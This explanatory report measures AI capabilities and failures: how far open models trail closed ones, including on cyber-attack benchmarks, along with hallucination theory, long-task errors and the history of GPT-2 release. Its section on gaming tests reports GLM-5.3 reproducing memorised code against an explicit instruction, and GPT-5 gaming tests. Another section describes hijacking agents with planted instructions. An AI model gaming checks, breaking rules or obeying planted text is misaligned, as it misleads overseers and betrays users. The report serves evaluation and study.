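The left column rises in even steps, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

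This convincingly explains many of the jumps, but they can still be harmful. A skill may improve smoothly and still have sudden practical consequences, because often only the complete result is useful. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an attacker who can crash a browser does not yet control the computer.

A test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 illustrates both points. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software into working attacks, and gives partial credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did not reach the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20. A score based only on complete attacks would have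 missed K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

Developers can use partial credit as a warning that an ability is emerging, but not to predict when it will be complete. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a base it already knew well, yet its model card says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A company cannot recall published weights, so it has to find such an ability before release and allow for further training by others. A score of zero on an all-or-nothing test is therefore weak grounds for publishing the weights.

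### Turning a score into months

A capability gap can be expressed in points or in time. If the best score rises 14 points a year, a model that is 7 points short is six months behind. Analysts more often measure the time gap by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score.

These two methods can disagree. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index when it came out on 16 June 2026, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. That 10.5-point gap corresponds to nine months at the average rate. But the first closed model to score at least 152.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 and came out on 18 November 2025, seven months before GLM-5.2. Closed models' scores do not rise steadily, so the estimated lag depends on the gaps between their releases.

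Errors of a few points in a model's score can also change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K3 scored 157.3. The first closed model to match this was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, 144 days before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for publishing K3's weights. But Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the lower score K3 would have been 228 days behind, and with the higher one 95 days. That range, about three to seven and a half months, ignores the uncertainty in the closed models' scores.

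The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a tie. Epoch AI estimated the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and took the average. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this measure, open models were four months behind. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Over the same period, open models scored an average of 8 points lower, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

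### The estimates compared

The most detailed public study of the gap is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. The study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

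GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap with closed models had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, about where Opus 4.5 did. That put it almost seven months behind. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

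Comparing models at equal token budgets favours the expensive ones. An attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same money would buy nearly two attempts with GLM-5.2 for each one with Opus, so the gap may be smaller in practice than the measured one.

CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with its own tests. It placed the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and its overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025). In October, Epoch used a version of its index built from cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

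*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the shortest estimate of the gap. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

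| Estimate | What it compares | Open model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | All benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
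| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the end date each estimate uses. AISI measured from one release to another. Epoch counted back from October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), but Z.ai's model card reports GLM-5.3 results from mid-August, so up to two of the 6 to 7 months may have passed after Z.ai finished the model. A gap measured to the current date grows by a day every day if there is no new open release. Raschka puts the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and at 93 days on 3 December.

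The choice of tests matters at least as much. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's index, but 144 days behind when the gap is calculated from Epoch's scores. Estimates differ even more for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Raschka puts it only 71 days behind, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that averaged four benchmarks, describes its release as the moment open models finally caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than a year old.

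Open models also tend to fall further behind on tests that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch gives this as one reason why its own estimate of the gap may be too low, and suggests that open developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects the same of Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*. He also takes the wider gap on AISI's simulated network as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. The private benchmarks support the suspicion in general, but AISI's two results are weaker evidence because they differ by less than three months and come from very unequal amounts of data.

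AISI's figures show that the gap between open and closed models narrowed on cyber tasks between 2025 and June 2026. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 caught up with all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded, so the figures don't measure the distance to the current leaders. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated network in July, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

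The gap in general ability hasn't steadily narrowed either. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. The gap in points can change within weeks. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime, and the index's tests also change between versions.

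Dborin's *Prediction* had used the same look-back method to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured 93 days.

### Is distillation the reason the gap is so small?

American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors, yet they lead by only a few months. One possible explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a closed model and uses the good answers as examples in post-training. This costs much less than finding out how to produce such answers independently. Distillation would also explain why open models follow closely but rarely lead.

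In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of distilling Claude, and Alibaba denied it. Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't establish how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude or how much Alibaba would have achieved anyway. The less Alibaba would have achieved without Claude, the more closed developers could widen the gap by blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers.

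After the accusation, American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese developers released no model that came near the top of the rankings. Many observers took this as confirmation that Chinese progress depends on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models went quiet for two months: has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), called it the clearest counterexample to that idea. Moonshot credits K3's advance to its new architecture. The release counts against the prediction that progress would stop, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier or found a way around the new defences.

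The Interconnects newsletter post *GLM-5.3* accepts that Chinese companies could use distillation, and mentions a recent paper with simple methods for extracting the written reasoning of closed models, but it doubts that distillation is the main cause. GLM-5.3's gains came from reinforcement learning at scale, which requires environments, the software to run them and methods for combining them. A developer cannot copy these from a chatbot's answers but can buy some of them, and American data companies have reportedly begun selling environments to Chinese developers. GLM-5.3 also has a narrower scope than its closed rivals, since it handles only text and its developer can concentrate on coding.

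Interconnects gives most weight to the time between finishing a model and releasing it, which it puts at days for Z.ai and months for OpenAI and Anthropic. If a closed developer tests a model for two months before release and an open one releases immediately, a three-month gap between public releases means a five-month gap in what the two can build. Blocking distillation would not change the part of the gap caused by this difference in release delays.

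## Where do language models still fail, and why?

A benchmark score shows how often a model fails, but not why. Models that can do a day's programming without help still confidently state falsehoods, make mistakes partway through long tasks, break explicit rules and obey commands planted in an email by a stranger. These failures have different causes, and developers have made much more progress on some than on others.

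### Which errors are most common?

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sampled about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets, which covered mathematics, medicine, coding, tables and the use of software tools. An AI model compared each wrong answer with a reference solution or with other models' correct answers, and named the first major mistake. It then sorted the mistakes into 17 categories, which the researchers call ErrorAtlas. The eight largest were:

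| Kind of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Leaving out something the task required | 15.6% |
| Misreading what the task asked for | 11.5% |
| Faulty logic | 9.1% |
| Misidentifying an object or concept | 9.0% |
| Miscalculation | 8.5% |
| Wrong format | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% |
| False or invented fact | 5.7% |

In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find all the ways to write 2,001 as the sum of three positive cubes. It listed all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 in its working but gave only one in its final answer.

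False facts may be common in everyday use despite their small share here, because the shares depend on the tests and few of these datasets cover obscure facts. On three hard tests of knowledge and reasoning, faulty logic made up 35% of the errors and miscalculation 22%. The labels are also rough. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the labelling model and compared 100 of the new labels with the old ones by hand, a quarter were for a different mistake. Many of the 83 models date from 2024, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of error that exist than to how often current models make them.

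### Confident falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining produces such errors and that the scoring of most tests then rewards models for continuing to make them.

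A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training data, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can learn one only from text that states it. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone who appears only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people missing from the data. A pretrained model imitates text in which writers state birthdays without hesitation, so it produces a date for these people too. Kalai and colleagues proved that, apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate on such facts is at least the share that appears exactly once.

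Their more general theorem compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often those statements really occur. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

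If a person's birthday is missing from the data, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364 and every date falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong only on the true half of the mixture, so the classifier's error rate is 1/2. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

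Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. But it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining trains a model to do.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted as fact only what occurs in the source of the training data. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements directly into valid and false ones. Rarity still explains only some hallucinations. The argument about one-off facts gives no reason to expect errors in references to books and articles that many web pages cite, yet models are notorious for making up references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes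 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but most tests penalise that. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

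Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is what each would score if a wrong answer cost 3 points:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per question, no penalty | Points per question, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.46 |

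By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, though it makes nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is greater than 3/4, so answering pays only above 75% confidence. For any threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t), which gives 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

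In a February 2026 test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were told the penalty for a wrong answer and could decline to answer. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Telling a model to answer only when it is at least 75% certain doesn't help much if the answers it treats as 75% certain are right far less often.

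The researchers also tested a check in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But when the question stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but we don't know how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that reward, because nobody has trained the same model under both kinds of scoring and compared the results. Developers also don't always put accuracy scores first, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores lower on accuracy than o4-mini.

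### Are hallucinations becoming rarer?

Developers have reduced hallucinations in general use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer in GPT-5 than in earlier models, especially when it reasons before answering. Web search also helps, because a model can copy a rare fact from a page instead of producing it from its weights.

Language models have made little progress in some areas, such as avoiding references to software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined code from five models and found that the share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. In a comparable earlier study, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often make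 up. The 2026 study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six mostly small and older open-weight models about invented concepts. The models explained a concept 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but wrongly said it existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it exists, and the models often accepted that assumption. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. However, models that often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of the difference between models is general caution.

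### Small errors over long tasks

METR's main time horizon rests on a 50% success rate, which is not good enough for most work. The invented model used earlier to explain METR's formula had a horizon of 128 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the same formula gives:

ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 = 7 − log₂(t), so t ≈ 2^2.4 ≈ 5 minutes

The 99% horizon is about 1/24 as long as the 50% horizon. If the slope of the curve stays the same as models improve, both horizons double at the same pace, and the 99% horizon needs 4.6 doublings to reach the 50% horizon's present length. At METR's recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 17 months. The real delay could be quite different, because slopes vary between models and a 99% success rate is very hard to measure. If one task in a hundred is faulty, even a perfect model scores only 99%.

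Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, and any such mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. If the agent checks its work and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the success rate rises to 90%. Programming suits agents well because running the code exposes many mistakes.

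Average scores also hide how much quality varies between attempts. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with a task from a 2016 statistics competition. Each entrant had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, working from a written description without seeing the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

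The researchers gave the same description to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times. Three of the programs did not run. Five made extreme errors, and in two of these the typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. Eight did about as well as mid-ranking experts in the original competition, and none matched the best. Small mistakes in the code, such as weighting the data wrongly, caused the failures.

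Anyone who looked at the output would notice an effect of 100 billion standard deviations, and an agent told to test its program on made-up data might notice it too. The study is therefore better evidence that quality varies than that such errors would cause harm. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since then.

Models also struggle in long conversations, because instructions accumulate and each new answer has to satisfy all of them. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 363 conversational tasks and grouped the tasks by which models failed them. All five models failed the largest group, 162 tasks that mostly came six turns into a conversation, but they all passed a group of 42 tasks set at the start of a conversation. This suggests that length matters, although tasks that every model fails may also be graded too strictly.

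### Unfamiliar problems and the "stochastic parrots" dispute

Language models can do well on a familiar problem and then fail when someone rewords it or changes the names. We therefore can't assume, as we usually can with a person, that a model that solves a hard problem can also solve an easier one of the same type. These failures are the main evidence for the view that models only copy patterns.

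The best-known version of that view comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. Critics reply that a system that learns from statistics can also learn something about meaning. Predicting the next word of a physics solution is easier for a system that has some representation of the physics, so training on prediction may produce such a representation.

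Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a strong form of the claim, that superficial patterns such as which words occur near each other explain everything models do. They described invented languages to several models without giving examples, and chose rules that go against the patterns of ordinary text. If a model followed these rules, familiar word patterns could not fully explain its behavior.

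One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models wrote a story in response to each of three prompts. The first asked for a story in English. The second asked for the same but also listed the rare pairs. The third presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in the second and third stories. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs in the first story, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third.

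In a harder experiment, models had to translate between two invented languages, applying about 15 rules at once. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it across would give the wrong meaning. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, sometimes produced exactly the expected translation. The researchers searched several large collections of training text and found no sign that the models could have memorised the answers.

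The models did much worse when the translation used mostly digits and punctuation instead of letters. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the right answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were 0.

The exact translations are good evidence against the strong claim, and AI's proofs of open mathematical problems are even better evidence, because the models had no existing solution to copy. But the drop on unfamiliar symbols shows that models remain much better at expressing a rule in forms that resemble their training data. The models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to have found human-like understanding. Bender's argument is partly about whether a system trained only on text can mean anything by its words, which a test of outputs cannot settle.

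Two failures that once looked basic, miscounting letters and getting arithmetic wrong, have largely disappeared. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out one letter at a time and correctly counts one. In arithmetic, GPT-3 usually failed to add five-digit numbers, whereas all five models in CAISI's July 2026 comparison scored at least 95% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning helps with both tasks because it lets the model work through a hard problem as a series of easier predictions.

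### Gaming the test and ignoring instructions

If the scoring program in reinforcement learning checks only the final answer, training can reinforce shortcuts the developer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported an example in October 2026. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In the first, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. A model that has memorised the original code can compare it with the altered version and see what changed. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for a conclusion the model had already reached. Using memorised code broke no rule, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same, but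 it made the test a poor measure of the ability to find unknown flaws.

In the second set, the testers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. A score based only on correctness would count these runs as successes, and training with such a score would reinforce the rule-breaking.

Closed models also game tests, as METR found with GPT-5. In Perrett and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT Codex 5.2 also ignored an instruction, about the form of the relationships in the data, but doing so made the results far worse. That was an ordinary mistake rather than a shortcut to a better score. Both kinds of failure are a problem for a user who needs the model to follow a rule.

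### Hijacking by hostile text

In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document to make an agent do something its user never asked for. An agent that handles email, for example, has to read messages from strangers. The user's request and a stranger's message both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in that format prevents the model from following a sentence in the message as a command. Post-training teaches models to give priority to the user, but this learned tendency can fail.

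CAISI tested this in a simulated office, where attacks arrived through emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that tries one attack after another and adapts them to the model. The system needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed models.

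The second result is more informative, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, while a serious attacker will look for new ones. But it is based on less evidence, since the adaptive attacks all had the same goal and arrived by the same route. Some of the closed models' advantage may also come from protections outside the models, because CAISI tested the American models with their providers' outer protections switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai puts around its hosted version.

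### Where each failure begins

Pretraining leaves gaps in models' knowledge, and makes them tend to fill those gaps with plausible text and depend on familiar forms. Overconfidence seems to come largely from post-training. In OpenAI's measurements, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by a co-author of the paper with the same title, argues that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero if developers stopped penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

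Reward hacking also begins in post-training, when the scoring program accepts answers that the developer would reject. Fixing it requires better checks during training, including checks on how the model reached its answer.

Other failures depend heavily on how people use a model. An error rate that is harmless in a single answer can ruin a task of a thousand steps, and attackers can hijack an agent only if somebody lets it read text from strangers. Users can reduce these risks without changing the weights, for example by having a person review the work at intermediate stages, or by not letting an agent that reads incoming email make payments.

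## What happened when developers withheld or released earlier models?

Between 2019 and 2025 developers tried nearly every level of access, from keeping weights in-house to letting people download them with almost no conditions. Most of these releases came with predictions of harm, such as mass-produced fake news, spam and fraud. Some of that harm arrived years later than expected, some has not appeared, and for much of it nobody kept count.

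### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. The largest could write news stories that looked convincing at a glance, though it usually took a few tries to get a good one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automated production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The company withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It expected others to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first, while researchers discussed what they should publish.

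In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, with time between the stages to look for harm. It gave selected research groups early access to the larger versions. One of them, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a scale of 10:

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
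| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. In another Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% is a result for GPT-2 working with a human editor.

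OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* put the accuracy that a working system needs at 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% of the flags would be correct.

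To test for misuse, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the model produced synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies. By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse" in practice, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Six months later, the GPT-3 paper described monitoring forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. Discussion of misuse had increased after GPT-2's release, but the researchers found no successful misuse.

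### Publicity or practice?

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Others shared the concern but disagreed with withholding the model. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it. Zhang concluded that the best defence against machine-written text was to make as many people as possible aware that it exists, and that releasing the model would do this. At most, Zhang argued, OpenAI should delay the release for a short period with a fixed end date.

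The argument supports publicizing a model better than it supports publishing its weights. OpenAI's announcement got wide press coverage even though the full model had not been released, and a website, TalktoTransformer.com, soon let anyone try the smaller versions. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, also rejected the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

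A more practical objection was that withholding GPT-2 would not stop others from replicating it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. That month two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text by similar models. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts from each version. Researchers could train detectors on these, but the samples covered only the generation methods OpenAI had chosen, and detectors often failed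 on text generated in other ways.

Defenders of the delay mostly valued it as practice. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was making one (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but could set a useful precedent.

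For a while, other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, and the Allen Institute for AI staged their own releases. Connor Leahy, then a student, trained a model of GPT-2's full size in 2019 and planned to publish it, but decided against it after other researchers argued that this would set a bad precedent. His model also turned out to be much worse than the original. But the arrangement depended on everyone agreeing to it, and the Brown students did not. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, describes such rules as insecure in AI research because researchers expect one another to share their software. Larger models were already out by November, when OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, but it kept to its schedule to complete its test of staged release.

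Clark reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). Every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better models, and so far with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use, filling the web with low-grade text to make money, was not on the list. Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining what a group as skilled as itself could do with the model, when misuse spread after simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made it easy. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 prompted some of the replications, since people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He doubts that any restriction could have lasted, because by his rough estimate the cost of training such a model fell from $50,000 to $250 in five years.

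### GPT-3 as a paid service

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began selling access through an API in June, but it did not publish the weights. There was more reason to worry about fake news this time, because people who tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. OpenAI gave two other reasons for the API: sales would pay for research, and few customers could have run a model with 175 billion parameters themselves. OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021.

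OpenAI used this kind of control in 2021 after discovering that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. The company told the game's developer to stop them, and the developer added filters. Players then complained that the filters blocked innocent stories and that staff could read private ones. If the game had run on downloaded weights, OpenAI could not have stepped in, but the players would have had more privacy.

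### EleutherAI and Leahy's case for release

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group published a large training dataset, the Pile, at the end of that year. It followed this with the weights of GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Leahy set out the reasons in a 2021 essay, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?*

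The essay's first argument is that some safety research requires the weights, above all interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some abilities appear only in large models, so researchers can't study them in small ones. Leahy thought it quite possible that the first AI systems to transform society would be scaled-up versions of GPT-3. In that case, researchers should study such models while they were still harmless, and GPT-3 had been in use for a year without a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

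The second argument is that withholding the weights would not stop anyone who mattered. Leahy estimates that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper and showed that simply scaling up a known design worked. Any well-funded group could then do the same, and the essay names six large models that others had already built. The essay also assumes that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause over 99% of the harm, and that secrecy cannot stop them.

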